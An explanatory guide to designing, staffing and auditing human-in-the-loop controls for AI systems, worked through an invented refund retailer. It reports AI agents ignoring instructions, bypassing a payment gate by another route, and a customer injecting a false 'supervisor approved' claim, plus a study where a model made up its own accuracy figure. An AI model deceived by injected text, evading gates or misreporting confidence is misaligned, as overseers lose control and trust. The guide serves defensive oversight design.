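# Human-in-the-loop controls for AI: setting triggers, routing escalations, piloting, logging and reviewing interventions

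## What a human-in-the-loop control is and the stages of its life

A human-in-the-loop control is a point at which an AI system's output or action waits for a person, or a person can still change it. Organisations build these controls into systems that read scans, screen job applicants and pay out money, and lately into AI agents, which use software tools to carry out a series of steps on their own. Researchers in aviation, nuclear power and industrial automation have worked for decades on the underlying problem of how a person should supervise a machine that is right most of the time.

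In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) draw on that older research for a general framework. They define human oversight as a deliberate human activity meant to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system and intervene when professional judgement, set criteria or the law calls for it. "Deliberate" means that the organisation has named someone, trained them and given them a place in the process, so a manager who happens to glance at a dashboard doesn't count. Oversight succeeds if harms become rarer and less severe. A human-in-the-loop control is narrower than oversight in this sense, because it is a single point where a person encounters the output of one system.

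### The parts of a control

Suppose an online retailer lets an AI system decide refund requests, 2,000 of them in each eight-hour day. The system sends 10% of the requests to a human reviewer. A review takes six minutes and costs $4. A wrong decision costs the retailer $80, whether it pays a claim it should have refused or refuses one it should have paid. (The retailer is invented, and the figures are round to keep the sums easy.)

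The *trigger* is the stated condition that sends a case to a person, such as a refund above a certain amount or a low confidence score. Handing the case over is an *escalation*, and the escalation rate is the share of all cases that are escalated, here 10%, or 200 cases a day. The *reviewer* is the person who decides the escalated case.

Designers also choose what the reviewer may do with the case. The options might include approving the system's decision, changing the amount, refusing the refund, asking the customer for a receipt, or passing the case to someone with more authority. Any act that changes, delays or stops what the system would have done is an *intervention*. An *override* is an intervention in which the reviewer replaces or refuses the system's decision, so asking for a receipt is not yet an override. If the only buttons on the screen are "approve" and "report a problem", the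 retailer has a weak control. Gaube and colleagues argue more generally that a person can intervene only if they understand enough to see that something is wrong and have the power to act on it.

A control also has a *deadline* for an answer and a *default action*, which is what the system does when nobody answers in time. Two hundred reviews a day at six minutes each take 20 hours, which is the work of two and a half people on full days without breaks. If the retailer employs two, they get through 160 cases, and the default action applies to the other 40. If the default is to release the system's own decision, those 40 requests go out unreviewed even though the trigger picked them as doubtful. If the default is to hold them, 40 customers wait and the next day's queue starts with a backlog.

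The last part is the *record* of what the system proposed, what the reviewer did and when. Without it, nobody can tell later whether the other parts worked.

### Before, during and after

A person can intervene before the system acts, while it is acting, or afterwards. Some writers reserve "human in the loop" for the first arrangement and call the second "human on the loop", but people use the terms loosely, so it is safer to ask what the person can still prevent.

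With approval before an action, nothing happens until someone agrees. The EU's AI Act, a 2024 regulation that sets duties according to risk, contains a strict example. Article 14(5) covers remote biometric identification, in which a system identifies people at a distance by, for instance, comparing their faces with a database. According to the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's compilation, the user of such a system may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. Police, border and asylum authorities are exempt from the two-person rule where the law considers it disproportionate. Approval is the strongest form of control and the most expensive. If the retailer wanted a person to approve all 2,000 refunds, it would need 200 hours of review a day, or 25 full-time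 reviewers, at a daily cost of $8,000. The reviewers would have to prevent 100 wrong decisions a day to cover that cost.

Under monitoring with power to intervene, the system acts on its own while a person watches and can correct it, stop it or take over, as when someone oversees autonomous vehicles. The weakness of this approach is that people are poorly suited to long stretches of passive monitoring, as Gaube and colleagues note. They think real-time oversight may be infeasible where several AI agents interact, so designers might also have to set guardrails before deployment.

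Review afterwards starts once the output has taken effect. In the same framework's radiology example, an AI tool marks suspected bleeding on head scans, a radiologist or emergency clinician makes the diagnosis, software records it, and a senior radiologist audits the decisions later. The audit may come too late to help that patient, but it can protect later ones and cover cases that no trigger selected. For the retailer, those cases are the other 1,800 requests a day, which the reviewers know nothing about.

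In a non-binding guide to Article 14, AESIA (2025), the Spanish agency for AI supervision, divides human oversight differently. It distinguishes three kinds: the ability to intervene in every decision cycle, the ability to intervene during the system's life and in the monitoring of its operation, and the authority to decide how, when and whether to use the system. AESIA acknowledges that the first is in many cases neither possible nor desirable. It adds that, other things equal, the less oversight a person can exercise over a system, the more demanding the verification and governance around it have to be.

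Most working arrangements mix the forms, which helps only if the people involved share information. Gaube and colleagues describe three layers of such an arrangement. In the real-time layer, a radiologist corrects a faulty report for one patient. In the systemic layer, a designer watches for drift over many cases and retrains the system. In the compliance layer, a hospital's compliance officer can order retraining based on patient reports. A radiologist who keeps correcting the same mistake can fix each report but not the cause, so they need a way to raise the problem with someone who can fix it.

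### From design to revision

A control's life therefore continues well after a reviewer clicks a button. The seven stages below are one convenient way to divide it.

| Stage | What people do | What they hand on |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Name the harm to prevent, choose the form of oversight, write the trigger, the permitted responses and the default action | A specification that says which cases need a person and what counts as a wrong decision |
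| Routing | Match escalated cases to reviewers with the skill, time and authority to decide them; set deadlines | A staffed queue |
| Pilot | Try the control on a limited scale, sometimes with the AI system's output switched off from any real effect | Measured error rates, review times and a score above which outputs can go out unreviewed |
| Operation | Decide live cases | Approvals, interventions and cases that ran past the deadline |
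| Logging | Record the system's proposal, the reviewer's response and the reason | Data that someone else can analyse |
| Review | Look for patterns in the records and re-examine a random sample of cases, including unescalated ones | Findings about the AI system, the trigger and the reviewers |
| Revision | Change the trigger, the staffing or the AI system, or stop the system | A new specification |

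The order is a little artificial, since logging happens during operation. Logging has its own row because the people who need the data are often not the people who produce it, and because missing data can't be recovered later. If the retailer stores only the final refund decision and not what the AI system proposed, nobody can work out afterwards how often reviewers disagreed with the system. Gaps in the design also cause problems later. For example, the retailer can't count errors in a pilot if nobody has said whether a goodwill refund to an angry customer is an error.

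Revising a control means returning to earlier stages, sometimes more of them than the people in charge expect. If the retailer finds too many mistakes among unescalated requests and widens the trigger from 10% of cases to 15%, reviewers will have 300 reviews and 30 hours of work a day. The queue will then need almost four reviewers instead of two and a half, and the pilot's figures may no longer hold because they came from a different mix of cases. Replacing the AI model also means repeating the pilot.

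Some evidence supports putting all this in writing before launch. Gaube and colleagues turned their framework into a template and filled it in for hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, writing down roles and decision thresholds exposed a risk that two designated overseers would each leave responsibility to the other. They were testing their own template, and the trial shows that documentation can reveal a gap but not that it leads to better decisions. The gap is still serious, because many organisations add a second person when they worry about the first. Article 14(5) at least requires the two people to verify the match separately.

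### Automation bias, and why a person's presence proves little

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Laziness explains only a small part of it. If the retailer's system is right about nine escalated refunds in ten, a careful six-minute check leads to the same decision as a quick glance nine times in ten, and the reviewer learns this. Organisations often make the bias worse. Gaube and colleagues mention productivity targets that reward rapid acceptance of AI outputs, and warn that people who rely on a system may gradually lose the expertise they need to oversee it. Explanations of the system's reasoning do not guarantee that reviewers will meaningfully understand it or intervene reliably.

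Reviewers also sometimes override a correct decision. This is a *wrong reversal*, and it costs the retailer $80, the same as any other wrong decision.

In the refund example, whether the control makes or loses money depends on how carefully the team reviews. Assume that 20 of the day's 200 escalated decisions are wrong. A careful team catches 18 of them, a *detection rate* of 90%, and wrongly reverses one correct decision. That leaves 17 fewer wrong decisions, worth $1,360. Review costs $800, so the retailer gains $560. A hurried team catches 12 and wrongly reverses four. That leaves eight fewer wrong decisions, worth $640, so the retailer loses $160. If the team approves everything, the retailer loses the $800 it spent on review.

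In all three cases a person looked at every escalated request, and each team could truthfully report 200 human reviews to management. The *override rate*, the share of reviewed cases in which the reviewer overrides the system, identifies the third team but barely separates the other two, at 9.5% for the careful team and 8% for the hurried one. Telling those two apart requires knowing which decisions were wrong, and that takes a test or a second, more careful look.

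Gaube and colleagues describe this problem when they write that the mere presence of overseers can create an illusion of control. They add that when a failure comes to light, blame can shift from the people who designed the arrangement to the reviewer who clicked "approve", however little chance that reviewer had of noticing it. Their paper synthesises other people's research and doesn't measure any reviewers, so it doesn't show how common the problem is. The arithmetic doesn't depend on how common it is, though, and a control that nobody has tested could perform like any of the three teams.

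### The legal floor in the European Union

The AI Act sets minimum requirements for some systems. It distinguishes the *provider*, which develops a system or has it developed and supplies it under its own name, from the *deployer*, which uses the system under its own authority. A firm that builds a system for its own use can be both.

Article 14 requires providers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Oversight measures must be proportionate to the risk, the system's autonomy and the context, and the provider can build them in or identify measures for the deployer to carry out. As appropriate and proportionate, the people overseeing the system must be able to understand what it can and can't do, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and bring the system to a safe stop. They must also be able to "remain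 aware" of automation bias, which is a modest requirement because a reviewer can be aware of the bias and still approve everything, and Article 14 sets no detection rate for reviewers to meet.

Article 26(1) requires deployers to take technical and organisational measures to ensure they use the system according to its instructions. Article 26(2) requires them to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers can largely decide how to organise their staff to do this. They have separate duties for logs and serious incidents.

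These rules do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were running late, but it did not change the wording of Article 14. Articles 14 and 26 now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the safety legislation in Annex I, such as medical devices and lifts. A system already on the market before its date is covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards, except that systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The Commission can also limit Article 14 for Annex I products where the product legislation already protects people at least as well.

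Annex III covers biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and public benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. Refund decisions, invoice matching, stock forecasts and replies to customer emails are not on the list. Judging from the list, most business uses fall outside these duties, though they are hard to count because nobody has to register them. Consumer and data-protection law still applies to them, but the AI Act leaves a firm to choose whether to add a human reviewer and to set its own standard for the reviewer's performance. One entry could still affect the retailer, because Annex III includes AI systems that monitor and evaluate workers' performance. A tool that automatically graded the refund reviewers could therefore be high-risk even though the refund system they check is not.

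## Deciding which cases go to a person

The retailer should send a request to a person when the review is likely to save more than the $4 it costs. This threshold is simple to calculate but harder to apply, because nobody knows in advance how likely a particular decision is to be wrong. Triggers are rough ways of estimating that likelihood.

### When a review pays for itself

Let q be the probability that the system's decision on a case is wrong, L the loss from a wrong decision and r the cost of a review. If the decision goes out unreviewed, the retailer expects to lose qL. Suppose for now that reviewers never make mistakes. A review then costs r and removes the whole expected loss, so it pays when

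qL > r, which is the same as q > r/L.

For refunds, a review costs $4 and an error loses $80, so r/L is 4/80, or 5%. A request with a 3% chance of error isn't worth reviewing, because the review would prevent an expected loss of only $2.40.

The rule goes back to C. K. Chow, who published it in 1957 for machines that read printed characters. Hellman and Raviv (1970) restate it in *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound*: the machine should decline to decide, or "reject", whenever the probability of its best answer falls below a threshold set by the relative costs of errors and rejections. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the rule doesn't require an exact probability. If a rejection costs a fifth as much as an error, the machine should answer whenever it is more than 80% likely to be right, so it makes no difference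 whether the true figure is 88% or 96%. The retailer likewise only needs to know which side of the threshold each refund is on, not its exact q.

Reviewers miss some errors. If they catch a share d of them (the detection rate), a review saves dqL instead of qL, and it pays when q > r/(dL). At d = 0.5, the threshold doubles to 10%. Worse reviewers should see fewer cases because each of their reviews prevents less loss for the same $4.

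Reviewers also reverse some correct decisions. Let f be the rate at which they do this. The system's decision is correct with probability 1 − q, so wrong reversals add an expected loss of f(1 − q)L, and a review pays when

dqL − f(1 − q)L > r, which is the same as q > (r/L + f)/(d + f).

With d = 0.82 and f = 0.02, the threshold is 0.07/0.84, or about 8.3%. Without wrong reversals, it would be 6.1%. A 2% rate of wrong reversals raises the threshold this much because it applies to all the correct decisions, and most decisions are correct.

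This formula gives a threshold of 6.1% for the retailer's careful team and 11.6% for its hurried team. The system was wrong in 10% of the cases each team reviewed, so the careful team made money and the hurried team lost money.

If a reviewer ignores the system's answer, decides the case afresh and is right with probability s, then d = s and f = 1 − s, and the threshold becomes 1 − s + r/L. For someone who is right 95% of the time, the threshold is 10% when r/L is 5%. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) derives the same threshold for an AI model that can hand its task to a stronger but still fallible model.

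When the retailer considers widening a trigger, it should look at the error rate, q, among only the cases the change would add. Suppose reviews would rise from 200 a day to 300, and 3% of the extra 100 decisions are wrong. The extra reviews would cost $400 and prevent at most $240 of losses. All 300 reviews could still save more than they cost on average, because the first 200 include so many errors.

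L also varies in practice. If a wrong refund loses exactly the amount paid, then even with perfect reviewers, a $20 refund is worth reviewing only if the chance of error is at least 20%, while for a $400 refund 1% is enough. Some losses, such as a wrongly refused disability benefit, have no sensible price. An organisation can still decide that a person must see all such cases, but it should admit that this is a judgement about acceptable harm rather than a calculation.

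### Fixed categories

A trigger can estimate L, q or both. Fixed categories mostly estimate L. The retailer may not know whether a $900 refund is correct, but it knows that a mistake would be expensive, so it can send every refund above a set amount to a person. It can send irreversible actions to a person for the same reason, since it may never recover a bank transfer, whereas it can cancel store credit the next morning.

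In an article that ITmedia (2026) published in Japanese, the research and advisory firm Gartner proposes five triggers for sending an AI agent's cases to a person. Three of them are fixed categories. The first covers subjects such as complaints, regulated advice and legal matters, which always go to a person however confident the agent appears. The second covers actions above a set business impact, such as a large payment or an important change to an account. The third covers attempts to act outside the agent's permissions, because the attempt itself is a sign of error. For example, an agent that tries to open the payroll system while handling a refund has made a mistake, even if it would only have read a file. The other two triggers are uncertainty and random sampling.

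ITmedia's article also separates triggers from checkpoints, the places in a workflow where a person can step in. A person can approve a plan before the agent acts, give guidance when the agent pauses partway, check an output before anyone receives it, or review a sample of finished work. Approval in advance makes sense only where a wrong action would do more harm than the delay, and checking an output works only if the system can hold the output until the check is done. For refunds, the output check is the natural choice, because the agent has already made a decision but the money hasn't been sent.

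*AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, guidance from Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, sets a tier of approval for each category of action. Operations that only read data need no approval. Low-risk changes need one reviewer. Financial transactions, data deletion and messages to outsiders need stricter approval, which may mean several reviewers or confirmation through a separate channel. AWS also warns that sending every action to a person leads to rubber-stamping. The retailer would have that problem if it followed the tiers literally, because every refund is a financial transaction and a person would have to approve all 2,000 a day. It has to divide the category further, by amount or payment method. The reading tier needs care too, because an agent that reads customers' medical details has caused a privacy problem before it changes anything. Neither AWS nor Gartner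 reports measuring how well its scheme works, and AWS sells the tools its page recommends.

Fixed categories miss many errors because most errors occur in ordinary cases. If only refunds above $300 go to a person, wrong $60 refunds keep going out unreviewed. Categories also work only when the software can recognise them. A refund's amount is stored in a database, but no field records whether a case is legally sensitive. A lawyer's list of keywords would miss a customer who writes that a kettle "gave my son a nasty jolt", even though the message raises a safety matter.

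### Low confidence and unusual input

The next two triggers estimate q. In their survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) distinguish two reasons for a model to decline to answer. It makes an "ambiguity rejection" when it can't reliably tell which answer is right for cases of this kind, and a "novelty rejection" when the case is too different from its training data.

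More training data often doesn't resolve ambiguity. Two refund requests may look identical on file even though only one customer is lying, and the model can't tell them apart until someone collects another fact. A low-confidence trigger suits these cases, provided the model's score reflects the ambiguity. The reviewer can then ask for a photograph or a receipt.

Confident errors get past such a trigger in two ways, the first of which is volume. Suppose the retailer's score is well calibrated, and the 1,800 requests it doesn't escalate each have a 2% chance of error. About 36 of them are wrong every day, compared with 20 among the 200 escalated cases. No reviewer sees those 36, and at a 2% chance of error the cost rule doesn't justify reviewing such requests individually. The retailer can reduce these errors only by improving the system or by finding some other fact that distinguishes them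 from the correct cases.

High confidence in a wrong answer is the worse failure. A model works out its confidence from the same information and learned patterns that produced its answer, so a mistake in either may not lower its confidence. If the returns policy changed last month and the system still applies the old one, it will refuse valid claims with the same confidence as before. A forged receipt that looks exactly like a real one will also get a high score. Such errors tend to repeat because the cause is the same each time, and a trigger that uses confidence alone would let them all through without review.

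Unusual inputs need a separate test because models often fail when they have to extrapolate. According to Hendrickx and colleagues, unfamiliar cases arise from gaps in the training data, faulty sensors, deliberate attempts to mislead the model, and gradual change in the world. A novelty check can run before the case reaches the model and works with any model, though a check that is entirely separate from the model can't learn from its mistakes. With a language model, the retailer doesn't know what was in the training data, so it can compare new requests only with those it has already checked, for instance by flagging the first claims for a new type of product.

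This trigger misses errors in familiar-looking cases, including the forged receipt and the outdated policy. It also escalates cases that are unusual but easy. For example, a simple refund request in Welsh may be new to the system.

### Accumulation, requests and chance

All the triggers so far check one case at a time. A customer who learns of the $300 limit can make six $50 claims, none of which stands out. An agent can also fail to issue a refund, retry with a different payment method, fail again and then look for another route, with each step permitted on its own. Accumulation triggers track totals such as refunds per customer per month, failed attempts per task and money paid out per hour. AWS recommends combining fixed properties of an operation with changing ones such as frequency, time of day, source location and recent anomalies, which would cover many of these patterns. Gartner's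 list has no separate trigger for accumulation.

A counter triggers only after the first few actions have gone through. People can also avoid a per-customer limit by using several accounts, or a monthly limit by spacing out their claims. The hourly total catches some of this, but on a busy sale day it may send hundreds of honest customers to the queue.

People affected by a decision often have information that the system lacks. A customer who was refused a refund, for example, may know that the parcel went to the wrong house. Letting customers ask for a person to review the decision brings in this information, which another look at the same file might not. But customers almost never complain when the system wrongly pays a refund, so their requests mainly reveal wrongful refusals. Some customers with a good case won't ask, because they don't know that software made the decision or don't have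 time to argue. A fall in requests could mean that the system has improved or that the option to ask has become harder to find.

Random selection catches few errors. If the retailer reviews 20 of the 1,800 unescalated requests each day and 2% are wrong, it finds an error about every two or three days. The reviews cost $80 a day and would save about $32 even if the reviewers were perfect, so random selection fails the cost rule as a way of stopping errors. The retailer still needs it to estimate the 2% error rate, because it is the only trigger here that doesn't depend on someone having guessed where the errors are. A small sample can miss a rare and catastrophic mistake for years, so random selection doesn't replace the fixed categories.

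### Can a model judge its own uncertainty?

Many AI agents have no numerical trigger. Their instructions are to ask a person when unsure, and the model decides when that is. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, April 2026) tests how well language models make this choice.

The researchers used records of human decisions and behaviour: whether hotel guests cancelled their bookings, whether a lender approved a loan, whether readers labelled a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer rated higher. They reported a fifth set, of moral dilemmas, separately. They tested eight models, two each from the Qwen3.5, GPT-5, Llama and Mistral families. Each model made a prediction, then saw its own answer and chose whether to act on it or escalate. In most runs, the prompt included a hint about how accurate a simple statistical rule was for similar cases, for example that the lender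 approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. The researchers varied the accuracy given in the hint to find the point at which each model switched from mostly escalating to mostly acting.

If a wrong answer costs four times as much as an escalation, the cost rule is to escalate when accuracy is below 75%. In runs where the models were given no costs, GPT-5-mini switched from mostly escalating to mostly deciding at 53% accuracy, and the smaller GPT-5-nano at 91%. Qwen3.5-9B switched at 56%, and a much larger Qwen model at 81%. For Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B the fitted figure was above 100%, so they would escalate more than half of their cases even if the hint put accuracy at 100%. None of these figures is wrong in itself, since the right one depends on costs that the models weren't given. But a company that replaced one model with another could see its review queue grow or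 shrink sharply even though nobody had changed a trigger, and it couldn't have predicted this from the model's size.

The researchers then told two models that a wrong answer was four times as bad as escalating, and counted how often each followed the cost rule.

| Condition | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy hint only | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning before answering | 61.9% | 73.2% |
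| Costs stated and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

More reasoning alone didn't help Qwen because, although its predictions improved, it escalated less often. With both changes, GPT-5-mini still made the wrong choice about one time in eight. The reasoning runs used only 50 scenarios per condition, so small differences may be noise.

Further training worked much better. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples that read the accuracy from the hint, multiplied the error rate by the cost ratio and compared the result with the cost of escalating. The model then chose correctly almost every time, including on the film data, which it hadn't seen in training. Without the hint, it chose correctly about 84% of the time overall, and between 48% and 68% of the time at the cost ratio of four. It still did the arithmetic correctly, but it made up the accuracy figure, usually between 75% and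 85%. The training hadn't taught it to recognise its own mistakes. If the retailer has a reliable accuracy figure for each type of refund, a line of ordinary code can do the same arithmetic.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju inferred each model's belief about its accuracy from how often it escalated without a hint, and found overconfidence in 201 of 304 combinations of model and type of case. GPT-5-mini looked well calibrated on average, with an implied accuracy of 80% against a true 78%, but it underestimated its accuracy by up to 38 percentage points on some loan cases and overestimated it by up to 27 on some Wikipedia comments. The method is indirect, the tasks had only two possible answers, and the study treated the recorded human choice as correct. The two OpenAI models were also the small versions of GPT-5, so larger or newer models may behave differently. It is therefore sensible for an organisation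 to measure how well the model it intends to use judges its own accuracy.

A second system can sometimes predict a model's errors better than the model's own score. Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Performance Predictors*, tried this for content moderation, where a language model decides whether posts or videos break a platform's rules. They trained a simple statistical model on the language model's past successes and failures. Its inputs were the probabilities the language model gave to its possible answers, the confidence it stated in words, and whether it had marked the evidence or the policy as inconclusive. On a set of English texts, with GPT-4o-mini as the moderator, a trigger that used only the probability of the top answer sent 339 of about 900 cases to review, while the trained predictor sent 148. Both caught about 100 of the 150 errors in the test, a figure calculated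 here from the published costs.

The reported costs are $138 for the first trigger, $38 for the second and $127 with no review, but the two trigger figures are too low. The formula adds the cost of every missed error and subtracts the same cost for every caught one, so it counts each catch twice. Counting each catch once raises the figures to roughly $224 and $123, which makes the trained predictor only slightly cheaper than releasing everything without review. The saving is small because Bachar and colleagues set the cost of a review at 64% of the cost of an error, so a review pays only when the case is more likely wrong than right. If a review cost 5% of an error, as it did at the retailer, either trigger would have paid for itself, and the better one would have saved 191 reviews. On a harder set of videos, the predictor cost more than no review for two of the nine models, even under the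 original formula.

A model's self-reported confidence is still worth recording, because it is a weak signal that becomes useful when combined with others. Bachar and colleagues cite earlier findings that these reports are poorly calibrated, but costs rose by roughly 5–15% when they left the reports out of the predictor.

Errors in the score matter more than refinements of the rule. If the retailer's system reports a 4% chance of error when the true figure is 9%, the case falls below the 8.3% threshold and no person reviews it, however carefully the threshold was set. Shaikh reaches a similar conclusion through mathematics and simulation, and identifies confidently wrong predictions as the main obstacle. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) offers a partial remedy. It shows that Chow's single threshold is not the best choice when the estimated probabilities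 contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each type of answer. If the retailer finds that its system is more overconfident about decisions to pay than decisions to refuse, or the reverse, it could use a different threshold for each.

A model's confidence can therefore serve as one trigger, once the retailer has checked the scores against its own cases during the pilot (statistical calibration). It shouldn't be the only trigger, and a high score shouldn't cancel any of the others.

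### Writing triggers that someone can test

Policies often say that the system must escalate "high-risk" or "uncertain" cases, but managers who agree on that wording can still disagree about many of the cases. A trigger is testable if two people with the same file would agree on whether it fires, and if software can determine this before the money goes out. The retailer might rewrite its policy as follows, with numbers that are only starting points.

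| Vague instruction | Testable trigger | Owner |
|---|---|---|
| High risk | The refund exceeds $300, or goes to a card or account that didn't pay for the order | Payments manager |
| Uncertain | The estimated chance of error exceeds 8.3%, on a score fitted to refund decisions that people have checked | Head of data |
| Unusual | The retailer has checked fewer than 50 decisions for this product type or reason for return | Head of data |
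| Suspicious pattern | This is the customer's third refund in 30 days, or takes their 30-day total above $300 | Fraud manager |
| Legally sensitive | The customer ticks "injury or safety problem" on the form, or the message contains a term on the legal team's list | Company lawyer |
| Unhappy customer | The customer chooses "ask a person to look at this" within 14 days of the decision | Head of customer service |
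| Quality check | A random-number generator selects the request, at a rate of 20 a day from those that no other trigger caught | Quality manager |

Any one of these triggers sends a case to a reviewer. Before launch, the retailer can run the list over last month's requests and count how often each trigger would have fired. The retailer planned for 200 a day, so if the total comes to 600, the owners have to agree on what to drop.

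Each trigger should have an owner who decides when its limit should change and is responsible for the cases it misses. Without an owner, the limit tends to stay where the first engineer set it. The lawyer should own the list of legal terms even though an engineer maintains the code, since the engineer can't judge whether "jolt" belongs on it. Assigning owners also reveals conflicts that a vague policy hides. The fraud manager will want a lower limit on repeat claims, but the head of customer service will hear from the honest customers it delays.

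### Keeping the gate outside the model

Triggers like these are simplest to introduce as instructions to the model, such as "ask a person before paying any refund above $300", but an instruction isn't a control in the sense used here, because the model can still make the payment. It will probably follow the instruction most of the time. If it does so 99% of the time and 200 requests a day need review, two refunds a day go out without review, and the system has no record that a person should have seen them.

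The model reads its instructions and the customer's message as one stream of text, so a customer can try to deceive it by writing that a supervisor has already approved the payment. AWS says a language model that reads this untrusted text must not make the final decision on a request's risk, because the text could lead it to mark the request as low-risk. AWS recommends using fixed logic for that decision, such as a policy engine or a set of rules, and allows a model's classification as an extra input that the fixed logic checks. The coding agent Claude Code does use a classifier model to sort its permissions. A safe way for the retailer to use one is to let it add cases to the queue but never remove them.

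In the refund system, the gate would sit in the payment service. The model sends a proposed refund with an order number and an amount. The service looks up the order in the retailer's database rather than relying on the model's summary, then checks each trigger. It pays if no trigger fires; otherwise, it holds the payment and creates a review. The reviewer's approval applies only to that order, amount and recipient, so the model can't get approval for $40 and then use it for a $400 refund. In the version AWS describes for its own workflow software, the workflow pauses and issues a token, and the reviewer's application holds the credentials for sending the token back. The model must have no other way to pay, because an agent that can also issue gift cards could bypass the gate on refunds.

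Standing approvals can let through actions that a person should have reviewed. Reviewers who approve the same harmless operation every day will ask to approve it permanently. AWS accepts this for routine work but advises limiting each standing approval to a specific command, set of parameters or resource, and keeping it open to audit and withdrawal. It also advises excluding higher-risk operations or having someone reconfirm them on a schedule. An approval for "replacement chargers under $15, to the original card" is narrow enough to check later, whereas one for "all refunds for electronics" removes the reviewer from a whole class of decisions, including some that nobody considered when agreeing to it.

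Fixed logic can also fail. If the order database contains the wrong amount, the gate applies the wrong limit every time. The confidence trigger still depends on a number from the model, and the legal trigger depends on the customer's wording. But an engineer can test the code with a $301 refund to see whether the gate stops it, and the result will be the same tomorrow, whatever the customer writes.

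## Routing escalations and staffing the review queue

Holding a $301 refund helps only if someone then approves or rejects it. The customer waits in the meantime, so the retailer needs enough reviewers to keep the wait short and a rule for the cases they don't reach.

### One escalation, step by step

Suppose a customer asks for a $340 refund on a coffee machine and the AI system proposes to pay it. The payment service holds the refund because it exceeds $300, and the AI system carries on with other requests. *Human-in-the-loop patterns*, developer documentation from the cloud company Cloudflare, describes a workflow for such holds that saves its state and can wait for months without keeping the agent running.

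The service sends the case to a role, such as "payments reviewer on duty", rather than to a named employee, who may be on holiday. The reviewer needs the customer's message, the order and payment records, the proposed decision, the reason for the escalation and the time left. The records, like those the gate checks, should come from the retailer's database, not the model's summary.

The deadline runs from when the case enters the queue. In Cloudflare's example, which handles expense claims, the software sends a reminder after four hours, alerts a manager after 24 hours and stops waiting after seven days. A refund desk would set these limits in minutes. A default action can also arise by accident. A basic example on the same page waits for an approval, then processes the expense without checking that an approval came. If an expired wait returns an empty answer, as a later example on the page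 implies, the basic version would pay claims that nobody had reviewed. Developers should test what happens when no reviewer responds.

The reviewer then chooses one of the permitted responses. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) lists six that software can support besides allowing and refusing: pause the agent, escalate, narrow the agent's permissions, modify the action, defer it until some condition holds, and roll back something already done. When a reviewer escalates a case, the time already spent should still count toward its deadline. Otherwise the case could pass between reviewers for a week without being counted as late.

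An edited action needs the same checks as the original. *SARC* (Besanson, 2026) proposes an architecture for controlling AI agents that sends any action a reviewer modifies back through the gate. If a reviewer means to cut the refund to $34.00 but types 3400, the $300 limit stops the payment again. A colleague should decide that second escalation, because the reviewer who made the typo may well approve it.

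Before paying, the service should also check that nothing relevant changed during the wait, since someone may have refunded the same customer by phone. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a Gradient Institute report for Australia's industry department, recommends checking an agent's authority at the moment of each privileged action, especially after a delay. If the reviewer refuses, the agent can propose something else, but in Besanson's design an expired deadline ends the agent's run.

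### Who can stop the system

A reviewer who notices that the system is still applying last month's returns policy can correct the cases on their own screen, but the system decides another 225 requests an hour that no reviewer sees. If the reviewer needs a manager's permission to stop the system and the manager is in a two-hour meeting, 450 more unreviewed decisions go out.

Reid and colleagues would give reviewers the authority to stop an agent, pause a workflow, revoke access to tools, roll back staged actions or force the system into manual mode. Not everyone needs all of these powers. The retailer could let any reviewer pause one type of refund, and make sure someone on every shift can stop all payments without asking first. Restarting should take more authority than stopping, because an unnecessary stop causes a few hours' delay while a premature restart repeats the errors. This discretion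 is in addition to any measured levels at which management must act.

The stop also has to reach whatever the system has started. Shutting down a supervising agent may leave the agents it launched running, so Reid and colleagues recommend passing the shutdown signal to them and giving each agent a time limit. In manual mode, three reviewers can decide only 240 of the 2,000 requests that arrive each day, so the retailer should decide in advance which ones they take first and what to tell everyone else.

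### When a second approver helps

Two reviewers who each catch 82% of errors will together catch about 97%, provided they check independently. But if either can reverse a decision alone, the second reviewer also adds wrong reversals. If 10 of 100 escalated refund decisions are wrong and each reviewer reverses 2% of correct decisions, the second reviewer catches about 1.5 errors that the first missed and reverses about 1.8 more correct decisions. If each kind of mistake costs $80, the retailer is worse off even before paying the second reviewer.

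A second approver makes sense when a wrong approval can't be undone but a wrong refusal can. If the retailer wrongly delays a $20,000 payment to a supplier, it can pay the next day and apologise, but it may never recover money sent to a fraudster. Two approvers also protect against a dishonest or deceived reviewer, which is a reason to require them for changes to the gate itself, such as a higher limit or a new standing approval. The second approver should see the evidence but not the first's answer, much as the AI Act requires separate verification of biometric matches.

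### How long cases wait

The retailer's 200 escalations a day come to 25 an hour. A reviewer who takes six minutes a case finishes ten an hour, so three reviewers can handle 30. But escalations arrive unevenly and some reviews take longer than six minutes, so cases queue even though the team has spare capacity. Besanson estimates the wait with the Erlang C formula, which A. K. Erlang published in 1917 for telephone exchanges.

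Let λ be the number of escalations an hour, μ the number of reviews one reviewer completes in an hour, and c the number of reviewers. The ratio a = λ/μ is the number of reviewers who would be busy on average, here 2.5. The probability that a new case finds everyone busy is

P = A/(A + B), where A = (a^c/c!) × c/(c − a) and B = 1 + a + a²/2! + … + a^(c−1)/(c−1)!

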